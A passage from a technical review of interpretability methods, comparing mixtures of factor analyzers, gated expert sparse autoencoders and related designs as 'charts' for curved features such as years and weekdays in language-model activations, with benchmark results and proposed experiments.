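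The main weakness is that each region groups activations that share their strongest features. A weaker feature gets its own regions only after the method has separated all the stronger ones, and it then needs a different region for each combination of them. Rumbelow's example is a colour word in a French or English sentence. Finer regions would separate red in French sentences from red in English ones, but no region would represent French alone.

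A mixture's axes might capture such weaker features, but Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, found that the axes don't do so reliably. The researchers generated data by adding together points from several known shapes, such as circles and spheres, and tested whether each method could recover the separate shapes. Mixtures of factor analyzers in their published form broke the shapes up or collapsed them, as did ordinary sparse autoencoders. The researchers' own method, which switches whole groups of directions on and off together, recovered 93% to 97% of each shape's variance. The test favoured this method because the data exactly followed its underlying assumption. Still, most of the field shares the assumption that activations are sums of several features.

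### Starting from a concept

In their steering test, Shafran and colleagues chose a centre at random and tested how well it promoted whatever it represented. Someone using a mixture usually starts with a concept instead and needs to find the component for it. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested this for six concepts with many values: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years.

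Each method first produced a shape in activation space for the concept, such as a direction, a flat subspace or a curve. The researchers then drew random points from the shape and moved the model's activations towards them while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, fluency and following the instruction. A fourth rating measured diversity, so a method whose answers mentioned only dogs would score badly on the concept "animals". The overall score is the harmonic mean of all four ratings.

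Appapogu and colleagues trained their own mixture models with 9,000 components and one to 16 axes. For each concept, they kept only the component whose average responsibility was highest for examples of the concept compared with other text. The table gives average scores over the six concepts.

| Model | MFA | SAE | Single factor analyzer | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.40 | 0.99 | 1.58 | 0.98 |
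| Qwen-3.5-4B | 1.30 | 0.89 | 1.25 | 1.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 1.12 | 1.23 | 1.71 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.92 | 1.25 | 1.45 | 1.75 |

The mixtures did better than the sparse autoencoders on the two smaller models and worse on the two larger ones. Four models are too few to tell whether size is the reason. The results also varied greatly between concepts, with a standard deviation of 0.44 in Llama and 0.64 in Gemma-3-27B.

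The single factor analyzer is in effect one chart, fitted to activations from examples of the concept. It beat the large mixture on three of the four models. If labelled examples are available, fitting a new chart to them seems better than searching for one in an existing mixture. Prompting was better still, except on the smallest model.

The mixtures were at a disadvantage because they could use only one component per concept, while the autoencoder could use up to 16 latents. A concept as broad as animals probably extends over several components. Coverage wasn't the only problem, though, since in Llama the mixture scored lower than the autoencoder on expressing the concept at all (0.56 against 0.73) as well as on diversity (1.07 against 1.39).

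The chosen components were very good for some concepts but not others. Appapogu and colleagues counted how many animals, countries and so on appeared in the answers, excluding the examples used to find the shape. In Llama, the mixture produced 64 new animals against 25 for the single factor analyzer, but only three new vehicles against 29. A large mixture may therefore contain an excellent component for one concept and no suitable one for another, and the user can't know which without testing.

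The benchmark results are also evidence that centres matter. On all four models, flat subspaces centred on the concept's average activation scored higher than otherwise identical ones through the origin. On Gemma-3-1B, random points around that average, with no preferred axes, scored 1.39, nearly as high as the mixture. The same method scored between 0.31 and 0.63 on the other three models, so a good centre isn't always enough.

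Days of the week come closest to testing a curved feature. PCA scored between 1.70 and 1.80 on all four models, as expected for a ring that fits in one flat subspace. On the three larger models, a smooth curve through the averages for all seven days scored 1.93, 1.71 and 1.73, better than PCA on two of them. The mixture's single component scored 1.34, 1.51 and 1.55 on Gemma-3-1B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen, but only 0.32 on Llama. Llama is the model in which Gupta and colleagues found seven separate clusters of weekdays. If the chosen component covered just one of those clusters, it would have produced the same day repeatedly, which would explain the low score.

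## Do gated expert dictionaries act as charts?

In Shafran and colleagues' mixtures, each region has only ten axes to describe all its activations. A more flexible design gives each region its own sparse dictionary and trains a router to choose which dictionary to use for each activation. The idea comes from mixture-of-experts language models, whose layers contain many small networks (experts) but use only a few of them for any one token. If each expert dictionary specialised in one neighbourhood of activation space, it would work much like a chart.

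### The Switch SAE

Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced one large sparse autoencoder with N smaller ones. Their router gives expert i the probability

pᵢ(x) = exp(gᵢ·(x − r)) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ·(x − r)),

where gᵢ is a learned direction for that expert and r is a learned offset that all experts share. Only the expert with the highest probability processes the activation. Each expert is a small TopK autoencoder with no constant term,

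Eᵢ(x) = TopK(xWᵢ)Dᵢ,

where Wᵢ is its encoder and the rows of Dᵢ are its directions. If expert i wins, the reconstruction is

x̂ = pᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x − b) + b,

with another shared offset b. Multiplying by pᵢ(x) makes the reconstruction depend smoothly on the router's scores, so gradient descent can train the router together with the experts.

Training aims to

minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + αN Σ fᵢPᵢ.

Here fᵢ is the share of a batch's activations that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert, and α sets the weight of the second term, the load-balancing loss. Without the factor α, this loss equals 1 if all experts get equal shares and N if the router sends everything to one expert with probability 1. Its main purpose is to spread activations evenly across the experts, though Mudide and colleagues found that it also improved reconstruction.

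### What routing saves

Switch SAEs were designed to save compute. Most of the arithmetic in a TopK autoencoder goes into scoring every latent, while a Switch SAE scores only the latents of one expert. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* tested them on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using about 820 million tokens. For the same total number of latents, Switch SAEs with 16 to 128 experts were always less accurate than an ordinary TopK autoencoder, but they needed roughly 16 to 128 times less arithmetic.

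The results changed when the compute per activation was the same, which allowed each expert to be as wide as the whole ordinary autoencoder. Switch SAEs with two, four and eight experts were all more accurate than the TopK autoencoder for the same number of active latents, and results improved with more experts. All three reached the TopK autoencoder's final error in under 20,000 training steps instead of 100,000.

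A reader of the paper's online version objected that the published code computed every expert's latents and then masked all but the chosen one's, so the training runs used far more compute than the graphs implied. The reader still expected the results to hold for code that skipped the unused experts. That seems right, since masking an expert and skipping it give the same output, so the objection affects the paper's claim about compute but not its claim about accuracy.

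*The Router Already Knows* (2026) tested a related design, in which each of the 128 experts in a layer of a language model has its own small dictionary. The model's existing router, kept frozen, selects eight of these dictionaries for each token. The implementation did less arithmetic but was not yet faster.

*Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports a conflicting result on accuracy. In the same layer of GPT-2 and at matched compute, a Switch SAE failed to beat a TopK autoencoder with only 1/32 as many latents. The size of the experts may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues used 32 experts with 768 latents each, no more than the number of dimensions in the activation. Mudide and colleagues used at most eight experts in their matched comparison, and these were probably much wider.

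### Copies across experts

Xu and colleagues attribute the poor result to duplicated features. A Switch SAE activates only one expert at a time, so a feature that occurs in many contexts, such as being inside parentheses, needs a copy in every expert that handles one of those contexts. They measured redundancy as the share of latents whose direction has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another latent's. Redundancy was high with one active expert and much lower with two or more.

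Xu and colleagues' own design, the Scale SAE, lets the router choose several experts, pools their latents and keeps the K strongest. It also amplifies the difference between each latent's encoder weights and the average for its expert. The router still selects whole dictionaries, but latents from more than one of them can help reconstruct an activation. Xu and colleagues report 99% less redundancy than in earlier expert autoencoders. With 32 to 128 active latents, the error was 37% to 43% below that of the next-best method. Going from one active expert to two made the largest difference, and adding more had little further effect.

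Does duplication count against reading experts as charts? Some of it would occur even if they divided a curve perfectly. Suppose four experts split a circle into quarters, with the shared offsets at its centre. An expert has no centre of its own, so it needs two latents to reproduce its quarter exactly, one pointing to each end of the arc. Neighbouring experts share an endpoint, so the eight latents have only four distinct directions. With one latent per expert, the mean squared error would be 0.18 for a circle of radius one, compared with 0.0077 for four charts that each have a centre and one axis. (These figures ignore the factor pᵢ(x).)

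The evidence from decoder directions is less encouraging. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson et al., 2025) reports that the decoder directions of Switch SAEs don't cluster in any particular way. We would expect some clustering if each expert specialised in one neighbourhood. In the Scale SAE, by contrast, only latents in the same expert had similar directions.

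Xu and colleagues also recorded which experts handled 1,500 past-tense verbs. When the router picked one expert for each verb, the verbs were spread widely across the experts. When it picked several, a small group of experts handled most of the verbs. A router that picks several experts therefore seems to group inputs by at least some linguistic categories, although past-tense verbs are not a curved feature.

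### How the gate divides activation space

Each cell of a linear router is a cone with its tip at r. Expert i scores higher than expert j when (gᵢ − gⱼ)·(x − r) is positive, and multiplying x − r by any positive number doesn't change the sign. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows that the cells are cones in the case without an offset. If several experts are active, the region that uses a given expert is a union of cones, which need not be convex.

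Cones can cut a circle around r into arcs, as in the example above, but all points on a ray from r go to the same expert, however far apart they are. In a mixture of factor analyzers, the log ratio of two responsibilities is quadratic in x. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses simulated data to illustrate the difference between linear scores, which give flat boundaries, and quadratic scores, which give curved ones. A curved boundary can enclose a region, so a component can cover a bounded patch.

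The two gates also learn from different information. A mixture model computes responsibilities by comparing how well every component explains an activation, whereas a Switch SAE computes only the winning expert's output. Its router can learn from the reconstruction error whether that output should be larger or smaller, but not whether another expert would have done better. An activation can therefore keep being routed to an expert that fits it worse than a neighbouring expert would.

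The load-balancing loss makes the cells match the geometry even less closely. Where the curvature is the same but the data are 32 times as sparse, minimising squared error makes patches only twice as long, whereas giving every patch the same number of activations would make them 32 times as long. The loss is only a penalty, so a router can give up some balance for accuracy, but the loss still encourages coarse cells for rare values.

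Mudide and colleagues left open how a Switch SAE's router directions relate to its experts' features, but routers in language models seem to share some geometry with their experts. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) found that in three mixture-of-experts language models, a higher router score went with a stronger response inside the chosen expert. *Mixture-of-Experts as Soft Clustering* (2026) found that sharper routing gave each expert a narrower range of inputs, which varied in fewer directions. A good chart would have these properties, though some of the paper's results on the number of directions reversed between synthetic and real data.

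But a cell in such a model rarely corresponds to one concept. *RouterInterp* (2026) took the sparse autoencoder latents that best predicted when each expert would be active and grouped them by meaning. The latents for one expert fell into about 11 groups on average, in both OLMoE-1B-7B and gpt-oss-20b. *The Router Already Knows* borrows a language model's own router, so its cells are ones the model uses, but each cell probably covers many unrelated neighbourhoods.

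### Parent latents that open a dictionary

In the hierarchical sparse autoencoder of Muchane and colleagues, the gate is itself a latent. Their starting point is earlier work suggesting that a category such as "dog" has one direction for the category and a small subspace in which the breeds are separate points. The top level of the autoencoder finds the 32 strongest parent latents. Each of these opens a small dictionary of child latents, and the reconstruction is

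x̂ = Σ (zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ SAEⱼ(Pⱼx)), with the sum over the active parents j.

Here zⱼ is the parent's strength and dⱼ its direction. The matrix Pⱼ reduces the activation to four or eight numbers, SAEⱼ finds the strongest child, and Uⱼ maps the result back to activation space. A parent has 16 children in a four-dimensional subspace or 64 in an eight-dimensional one. In one fitted model, a parent for marriage had children for divorce, engagement and marriage itself.

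Muchane and colleagues trained these models on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. Adding children reduced the reconstruction error at every size tested, and a model with 64 children per parent matched a standard autoencoder that needed four times the compute. The latents also depended a little less on language. The eight strongest latents for an English sentence and the eight strongest for its French translation differed by 8.4 latents on average, compared with 9.8 for a standard autoencoder. Two sets with no overlap would differ by 16.

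This design resembles a chart, with the parent's direction as the centre and the child subspace as the axes. But the parent's strength varies, so it gives a line of possible starting points rather than one location. More importantly, only one child is active per parent, so the offset always lies along one of 16 directions, even though the subspace has four dimensions. That suits seven separate weekdays better than a continuous range of colours, where each child would have to cover part of the range.

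*Digging Deeper* (2026) relaxes this restriction in a similar model called HiSAE, which allows several active children per parent. The children take the whole activation as input instead of a small projection of it. Several children together could describe a continuous position, though the training objective does not require them to.

In either model, the architecture prevents a child from being active without its parent, so this pattern is not evidence that the model has learned a real hierarchy. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) mentions a later hierarchical design that adds a condition on reconstruction for this reason.

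### Mixture of Decoders

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, applied gating to a computation instead of a set of activations. Their Mixture of Decoders replaces a language model's MLP layer, the part of each block that transforms every token's activation separately. It first computes a list of hidden values z from the activation x, as the original layer does, and then outputs

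y = Σ aₙWₙᵀz.

The gate computes a score for every expert from x, keeps the K highest as the weights aₙ and sets the rest to zero. Each expert is a linear map Wₙ. Storing all of the maps for GPT-2 separately would take about 51 billion numbers, since there are 21,490 experts. Oldfield and colleagues therefore build every map from one shared matrix D and a short list of numbers cₙ for each expert:

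Wₙ = D diag(cₙ).

An expert multiplies each coordinate of a common output by its own factor. If none of the factors is zero, Wₙ has the same rank as D, so a single expert can produce outputs in as many directions as the original layer. The whole replacement has 37.7 million parameters.

The researchers tested the Mixture of Decoders in four language models with up to 3 billion parameters. They compared it with transcoders, which replace an MLP layer with a much wider one in which only a few hidden units are active. When they swapped each one into a language model, the Mixture of Decoders preserved the model's predictions better at every sparsity level. Its reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller.

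Individual experts detected known topics and steered text about as well as transcoder latents. One expert was usually shared and applied a common base transformation, while the others specialised. The model could also be trained without a shared expert, with slightly lower accuracy.

High rank makes these experts accurate but unlike charts. A chart for a curve should allow movement in only one or a few directions, but an expert here barely restricts the output. The rule for turning inputs into outputs is local. Two activations that use the same experts with the same weights go through the same linear map from z to y. That map may help explain what the layer does there, but it doesn't give either activation a position on a curve.

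### How the designs compare with a mixture of factor analyzers

| Design | Own centre? | Inside each expert | Gate | Purpose of the cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of factor analyzers | Yes | A few axes, all in use | Follows from the fitted centres, axes and noise | Following the shape of the data |
| Switch SAE | No | A sparse dictionary | A linear router with its own parameters | Saving compute |
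| Scale SAE | No | A sparse dictionary | A linear router that picks several experts | Saving compute with less duplication |
| Hierarchical SAE | Partly, through the parent's direction | One active child in a low-dimensional subspace | The parent latent | Following a hierarchy of concepts |
| Mixture of Decoders | No | A linear map of high rank | A linear gate with its own parameters | Replacing a layer accurately with specialised parts |

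All the gated designs learn the gate and the experts together. Their gates have their own parameters, except in the hierarchical autoencoder, where the parent latent also contributes to the reconstruction. That makes the hierarchical autoencoder the closest of the four to a mixture of charts. A Switch SAE is better described as an ordinary sparse autoencoder that restricts which latents can be active together.

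A design built to save compute could still end up following a curve. Mudide and colleagues noticed that Switch SAEs did particularly well when few latents were active, and suggested that the most useful latents for an activation tend to belong to the same cluster. This is indirect evidence for some local structure, but it doesn't show that a cell corresponds to a stretch of a curve.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether gated expert dictionaries act as charts. The closest is the experiment by Fel and colleagues with sums of known shapes, which included SMixAE, a design made of small expert autoencoders. For each shape, they found the expert that best predicted the shape's presence and measured how much of the shape's variance it reconstructed. SMixAE averaged 71%, compared with 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 38% for a mixture of factor analyzers. Allowing negative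 strengths and selecting whole experts by the size of their output raised SMixAE's score to 85%. But this test measures whether one expert holds a whole shape, so an atlas of small charts would score badly even if the charts followed the shape perfectly.

A simple, direct test would be to take the sentences about 199 different years that Bhalla and colleagues used, pass their activations through a trained Switch SAE, and record which expert the router selects for each year. If the experts act as charts, the router should select each one for an unbroken run of years. If it selects one expert for 1907, 1917 and 1927 but not for the years between, it is grouping years by their final digit instead.

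## Do charts keep a curved feature whole, or tile it again?

Mixtures cut curved features into pieces too, and their training objective encourages it. Each piece does carry more information than a latent, because it has directions of its own as well as a location. Whether that keeps a feature such as the year "whole" comes down to four tests:

- One unit, or a small fixed group of units, covers the whole feature.
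- A coordinate changes smoothly along it.
- The number of units is small for a feature of its dimension.
- Someone can find the group without labelled examples.

A unit here is one latent or one chart. The year is the best running example because it takes many values in a fixed order, but some published results cover only days of the week.

### Does one unit cover the feature?

In the sparse autoencoders that Bhalla and colleagues trained, the latents split the years by decade and final digit, so no small fixed group of latents covers all the years.

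A single chart could cover the whole year helix, because the helix is visible in three dimensions and each component that Shafran and colleagues fitted has ten axes. That chart would then be an ordinary flat model of the feature, much like capture in a sparse autoencoder.

Maximum-likelihood training favors tiling a curved feature over keeping it whole. For example, suppose the data are points around a circle of radius one, with noise of standard deviation 0.05 in each direction. One component with two axes reconstructs the circle perfectly but is a poor probability model, because it puts much of its probability in the empty interior. Eight components with one axis each stay close to the circle and raise the average log-likelihood by about 1.6 per point, equivalent to a density five times as high. A mixture with spare components therefore does better by dividing the circle. But the components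 also have to cover everything else in the training text, so a rare feature might stay whole while a common one gets divided.

The fitted mixtures are consistent with this. Larger mixtures had narrower components, whose centres were no better for steering than those of smaller mixtures. Shafran and colleagues take this as a hint that extra components mostly split broad concepts further.

The nearest thing to a direct comparison is the steering benchmark of Appapogu and colleagues. These are its overall scores for days of the week, out of 2:

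| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One component of a large mixture | 1.34 | 1.55 | 0.32 | 1.51 |
| Up to four SAE latents | 0.61 | 0.54 | 1.40 | 1.31 |
| One factor analyzer fitted to days | 1.80 | 1.72 | 1.80 | 1.84 |

A component that produced only one day would score zero for diversity and therefore zero overall. On three of the four models, then, the chosen component covered more than one day. It also beat the latents on those models, although the latents were at a disadvantage. Four latents can't cover seven days if each day has its own latent, and the benchmark gave the latents no centre to start from.

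The last row shows that one chart can represent the weekdays well when it is fitted to labelled examples. Components that a mixture finds on its own come fairly close to that result on some models but fail badly on Llama. The activations used to find each shape came from the word just before the day's name, so they may reflect the model's prediction of a day more than its representation of one it has read.

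### Does a coordinate change smoothly?

Latents do better on this test than their reputation suggests. Each year latent's strength rises and falls smoothly over a range of years, and these ranges overlap, so someone who knew which latents belonged together could estimate a year from the relative strengths of neighbouring latents. The latents' directions are even more useful. Bhalla and colleagues took the top three latents for days and the top three for colours, and projected the activations onto the subspace spanned by each trio's directions. This showed the continuous shape more faithfully than plotting the latents' strengths.

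A chart with one axis gives the position directly as a single number. With ten axes, any rotation of the axes fits equally well, so the direction in which the years increase could be any combination of the ten, and finding it requires labelled years.

The published examples show little about what happens between the two ends of an axis. One Llama component covers US city names. Moving along one of its axes promotes East Coast places such as Hartford, Stamford and Brooklyn, and moving along another promotes words for suburbs. If position on the first axis tracked longitude, the component would be a real chart of a map. But a list of promoted words can't show whether Chicago lies between Brooklyn and Los Angeles, and Shafran and colleagues labelled axes from the most extreme contexts at either end.

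A chart can also have a coordinate that the model uses but that doesn't run along the curve. Gupta and colleagues found that in sentences such as "It was 9 am on Monday", the clock time moved the activation almost at right angles to the plane of the weekday ring, with 99.8% of the variation between hours outside that plane. Steering along the part of this variation outside the plane changed the hour the model predicted by one to two hours. A chart centred on Monday might therefore have an axis from early to late that the model uses, but moving along it would never reach Tuesday.

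### How many units does it take?

The minimum number of charts depends on a feature's overall shape and has little to do with its dimension. *Learning Tangent Bundles and Characteristic Classes with Autoencoder Atlases* (2026) builds atlases from small autoencoders, whose charts can bend, and proves that the minimum depends on a property of the shape called its covering type. An open curve such as the years needs only one chart, while a closed loop needs three if each overlap has to be in one piece.

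The more a feature bends, the more flat charts it can need. Suppose the year helix turns once every ten years. At eight one-axis charts per turn, 199 years would need about 160 charts, but a single chart with three axes would also cover the whole helix. The diluted arrangement typically uses about ten times as many latents as the embedding dimension, or about 30 for such a helix. A feature could therefore need far fewer charts than latents or far more, depending on how many axes each chart has.

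Charts need fewer pieces than latents that are active one at a time, which are about as inaccurate on a circle as charts with no axes. But neighbouring latents usually overlap, and four latents with two active at a time can reproduce a circle around the origin exactly.

Overlap also saves space on longer curves. A row of ten latents, with each neighbouring pair active in turn, gives nine flat pieces, and every latent except the two at the ends is used in two of them. Nine one-axis charts would store 18 vectors instead of ten. Ten overlapping latents were enough to reproduce the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku closely, so it would be hard for charts to improve on that.

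### Finding the group without labels

The best method for grouping latents doesn't carry over to charts. It relies on the Ising couplings between latents. Bhalla and colleagues average the signs of the couplings over all pairs in a group, and they count a large group as shattering if the average is near −1.

Most activations in a mixture belong almost entirely to one component, so any two components exclude each other. Charts that cover a curve would therefore score −1, which counts as shattering by this definition. But unrelated components, such as one about films and one for the word "National", would also score −1, so the couplings can't show which components belong together.

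Distances between charts' centres can be used to group related charts. Shafran and colleagues linked each component to those with the nearest centres, then searched the resulting graph from selected components, visiting their neighbours first and then the neighbours' neighbours. One such search collected components about happiness, surprise and other emotions, although no single component covered emotions in general.

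Bhalla and colleagues consider a set of landmark points that cover several separate curves or surfaces to within a distance ε. If the shapes are at least δ apart, and δ is much larger than ε, linking every pair of landmarks closer than a threshold between 2ε and δ − 2ε produces exactly one connected group per shape. Chart centres are similar enough to landmarks for the same reasoning to apply. The separation condition is harder to meet, because mixtures fitted to ordinary text cover all of it and themes shade into one another, so a search that starts at "happiness" has no obvious place to stop.

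Linking pieces by distance can also join the wrong parts of a curve. Suppose again that the year helix turns once every ten years, now with radius r, and that it rises by a each year. Consecutive years are √((0.618r)² + a²) apart, and years a decade apart are 10a apart. If the helix rises by less than about 0.62r per decade, 1907 is closer to 1917 than to 1908. A search through the graph could then go from 1907 to 1917 to 1927, grouping years that share a final digit.

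Distance between centres is also much like similarity between latents' directions as a measure. If all the centres have the same length, the two measures rank neighbours in the same order. Grouping latents by direction joins distant parts of a curve only if there are enough pieces in between, and the graph is therefore likely to have the same weakness.

### Do neighbouring charts lie along one curve?

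Shafran and colleagues also measured how often neighbouring components are related. They took 670 components from their 8,000-component mixtures, found the three nearest neighbours of each, and had GPT-5-mini count how many shared the component's theme. At least one neighbour shared the theme for 61% of components, at least two for 36%, and all three for 20%.

About 39% of all the neighbours therefore shared a theme. If related neighbours were scattered at random, 77% of components would have at least one among their nearest three, and 6% would have all three. The actual distribution is less even, so some themes form dense neighbourhoods while 39% of components have no related neighbour among those three.

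The paper doesn't report how often three randomly chosen components would pass, so the result is hard to interpret. The judge's instructions were fairly loose. A neighbour counted if its theme was clearly related "even if a bit different", though the judge was also told to be conservative.

Even a strict judge couldn't have shown that the components follow a curve, because ordinary clusters could pass the same test. Happiness and surprise are both emotions, but the test doesn't require one to come before the other, or anything to lie between them. A component's axes do affect which contexts the judge reads, because a context's likelihood depends on the component's shape as well as its centre. But the test picks neighbours only by the distance between their centres, and doesn't check whether their axes line up.

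The figures put a rough limit on how common curves could be. In an evenly spaced chain of three or more charts, every chart has at least two others in the chain among its nearest neighbours, as long as nothing else is closer. Only 36% of components had two related neighbours. Long chains could still be more common than that if components for other features are closer, which is a real possibility. Gupta and colleagues found that the same weekday in different pieces of web text varied by 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart. Most of this spread came from context that moved all seven days together, and removing that shared shift reduced it to 0.23. The nearest centre to a Monday component could therefore easily be Monday in another kind of text.

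*A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (2026) uses a procedure that would support a stricter test. It also clusters activations and links neighbouring centres, but then fits principal axes to each cluster. For each linked pair, it computes the coordinates of activations in the overlap under both sets of axes. Two charts on the same curve should give the same direction for the curve where they overlap, while clusters that merely share a topic need not have matching directions.

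### Following the years through a mixture

No published study seems to have followed a labelled curve from one component of a fitted mixture to the next. Appapogu and colleagues included days and years, but used only one component for each. Bhalla and colleagues trained a mixture of factor analyzers at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, the layer where they found the year helix. They left this mixture out of their main experiments because it explained only about 55% of the variance, below their 85% threshold.

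The experiment would not be difficult, because Shafran and colleagues have released mixtures for layer 22 of the same model. One could collect activations at that layer for the 199 years. Each year should appear in several dozen different sentences, since one activation per year would leave too few in each component. One would then record, for each activation, which component has the highest responsibility and which latents of a sparse autoencoder at that layer are active.

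The assignments alone would rule out some possibilities. If one component takes nearly all the years, the mixture has kept the feature in one piece. Otherwise, the assignments can be read like those of a Switch SAE's router. A component that takes an unbroken run of years covers a stretch of the curve, and one that takes years ten apart groups them by final digit. On synthetic data, Bhalla and colleagues counted a latent only if it was active on at least 10% of a feature's points. That threshold would need to be lower here, because 20 equal charts would each cover only 5% of the points and none would be counted.

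Plain clusters could also produce unbroken runs, so the axes need a separate test. Within each component, one could fit a direction to the even years and use it to predict the odd ones. If the predictions are clearly better than guessing the middle of the run, the component has a coordinate for the year, and steering along that direction should move the model's answer through the years in order. If they are no better, the component is only a tile that marks the run's location.

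Another check is to measure how much of the step from one component's centre to the next lies along the first component's axes, which doesn't require labels for the years within a component. On a circle with eight one-axis charts, the first chart's axis accounts for 85% of the step's squared length. Ten random axes in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would account for about 0.24%. Real components probably share some directions whatever they represent, so the fair comparison is with steps to components unrelated to years. If the axes account for a clearly larger share of the steps between successive stretches of years, the same measurement could be run on all 32,000 components to look for unlabelled curves.

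## Can one chart per activation cope with many features at once?

In a report about a football match, the activation for the word "Monday" encodes a weekday and a topic, and perhaps a time of day. A mixture has to assign that activation to a single component. If activations are sums of features, as most of the field assumes, a mixture has the wrong form for them, even if its charts fit any one curve well.

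### The objection

The objection has three premises: a mixture draws each activation from one component, each activation is a sum of parts from several features, and those parts vary freely enough that the number of combinations multiplies.

By definition, a mixture model generates each data point from one component. *Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers* (2012), like other accounts, gives each data point one indicator variable that picks the component. Responsibilities don't change this because, as Fel and colleagues point out, they express uncertainty about which component produced the activation, not the presence of several features. Suppose one feature contributes (1, 0) and another (0, 1). Their sum is (1, 1), but an even blend is only (0.5, 0.5), and no other blend reaches the sum either.

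Bhalla and colleagues contrast two models of an activation x:

One label: x = U_ℓ z + ε, with a single label ℓ for each x.

Additive: x = Σ mᵢ, with the sum over the features i in S.

In the one-label model, U_ℓ spans the subspace for label ℓ, and z is the position within it. A mixture of factor analyzers has the same form with a centre added. In the additive model, mᵢ is a point on the curve or surface of feature i, and S is the small set of features present. Bhalla and colleagues call this an "additive mixture of manifolds", although it isn't a mixture in the statistical sense. Fel and colleagues note that a mixture of factor analyzers is the special case in which S always has one member.

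Bhalla and colleagues give two reasons why methods built on the one-label model don't work for activations that are sums of several features. First, many of these methods write each data point as a combination of other points from the same subspace, then group points that appear in each other's combinations. If a point is a sum, its combination must draw on every feature present, so the groups merge. Second, such a point has no single correct label. One can still cluster the directions in a dictionary, but not the activations themselves.

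Some direct evidence supports the premise that features add. When Gupta and colleagues paired seven weekdays with 22 clock times, the first principal component mostly tracked the hour, and the next two contained the weekday ring. Different contexts in web text shifted the ring without rotating it. One would expect both results if day, hour and context simply add.

This is still only one concept, and Bhalla and colleagues say they don't claim that real networks satisfy the additive model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also warns that evidence from probes or steering can support linear representation without establishing superposition. That caveat does little to weaken the objection, which requires only that a few features add up, whereas superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions.

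### How the combinations multiply

Suppose each activation is the sum of one point from each of three curves, and each curve needs eight charts with one axis. Modelling the curves separately takes 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 charts. Modelling them jointly, with one chart per activation, takes a chart for every combination of stretches, or 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. Each joint chart also needs three axes to follow all three curves, so the joint atlas stores 2,048 vectors, compared with 48 for the separate charts. We can fit each separate chart to an eighth of the data, but each joint chart to only 1/512 of it. With ten curves, separate modelling takes 80 charts and joint modelling takes about 1.07 billion.

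The features present also change from one activation to the next. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) counts Σ C(n, i) possible sets of active features when at most k of n features are active, where i runs from 0 to k and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i features. For 1,000 features and at most four active, that is about 42 billion sets, while the largest mixtures Shafran and colleagues fitted have 32,000 components.

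This explains much of the mixture's poor result on the data Fel and colleagues generated by summing known shapes, where it recovered 38% of each shape's variance. Each point summed four of 128 shapes, which allows about 10.7 million combinations. With only 300,000 training points, a mixture could not have learned a component for each combination, even with unlimited capacity.

Joint charts also make the separate features harder to find. Bhalla and colleagues consider two features in perpendicular subspaces, where every point of the second feature is at least δ from zero. They prove that if a set of landmarks covers the sums of the two features to within ε, every landmark is at least δ − ε away from the first feature's curve. Likewise, no joint chart has its centre on the curve for the year if a topic always accompanies the year.

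Averaging the centres that share a stretch of years still recovers that part of the curve, shifted by a constant, as long as each average covers the same range of topics. But this requires knowing which centres share a stretch, and the mixture doesn't provide that information.

### What a small mixture does instead

A mixture with too few components to cover every combination of feature values uses them to divide up the strongest source of variation. For example, when the data are the sum of two independent circles in perpendicular planes, with radii 3 and 1, eight centres with no axes give a mean squared error of 1.45 if they divide only the large circle. The error is 2.30 if they divide the large circle into four and the small one into two. Splitting the small circle as well gives a lower error only from around 16 centres.

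Two axes per component reproduce the small circle exactly, because it lies in the same plane everywhere. But within each of the eight arcs, the variance along the large circle is about 0.45, less than the 0.5 in each direction of the small circle. A component with only two axes would therefore use both for the small circle, leaving its chart with no coordinate for position along the arc. A third axis would bring the error down to 0.005.

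Even when a mixture divides a strong curve neatly into pieces, the axes within each piece may describe features other than the curve. The noise term absorbs any variation the axes don't capture, which makes the pieces thicker.

Shafran and colleagues used ten axes, which leave room for one coordinate along a main curve and three weaker features of three dimensions each. The sparse autoencoders in Bhalla and colleagues' study mostly used 64 to 256 latents per activation, which suggests more than four features at a time, even if several latents serve each feature.

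### Do real activations combine so freely?

The figure of 512 assumes that every combination of features occurs. Ordinary text rules out many of them, and a mixture needs charts only for those that are reasonably common. Shafran and colleagues found that Gemma's activations cluster mainly by token and Llama's mainly by theme, so one strong feature may strongly influence which others are present. This argument is reasonable but limited, because a mixture returns clusters whatever the data look like. Coherent clusters show that some features dominate, but not that the weaker ones depend on them. Rumbelow's colour words, which need separate regions for French and English, are a small example of how combining features multiplies the number of regions.

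Another reply is that activations vary in only a few ways locally. Shafran and colleagues cite 2025 studies by Lee and colleagues and by Saglam and colleagues, which found that representations span many directions overall but have a low intrinsic dimension locally. If ten continuous features varied independently around a typical activation, the local dimension there would be at least ten, so a low local dimension is evidence against many features varying at once.

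Local dimension measures how many axes a region needs, but not how many regions there are. Twenty features that are each either present or absent have about a million combinations. Each combination is an isolated point with a local dimension of zero, yet a mixture could need a separate component for each. Estimates of local dimension also tend to be too low when the true dimension is high, because points then have few close neighbours even in a large sample.

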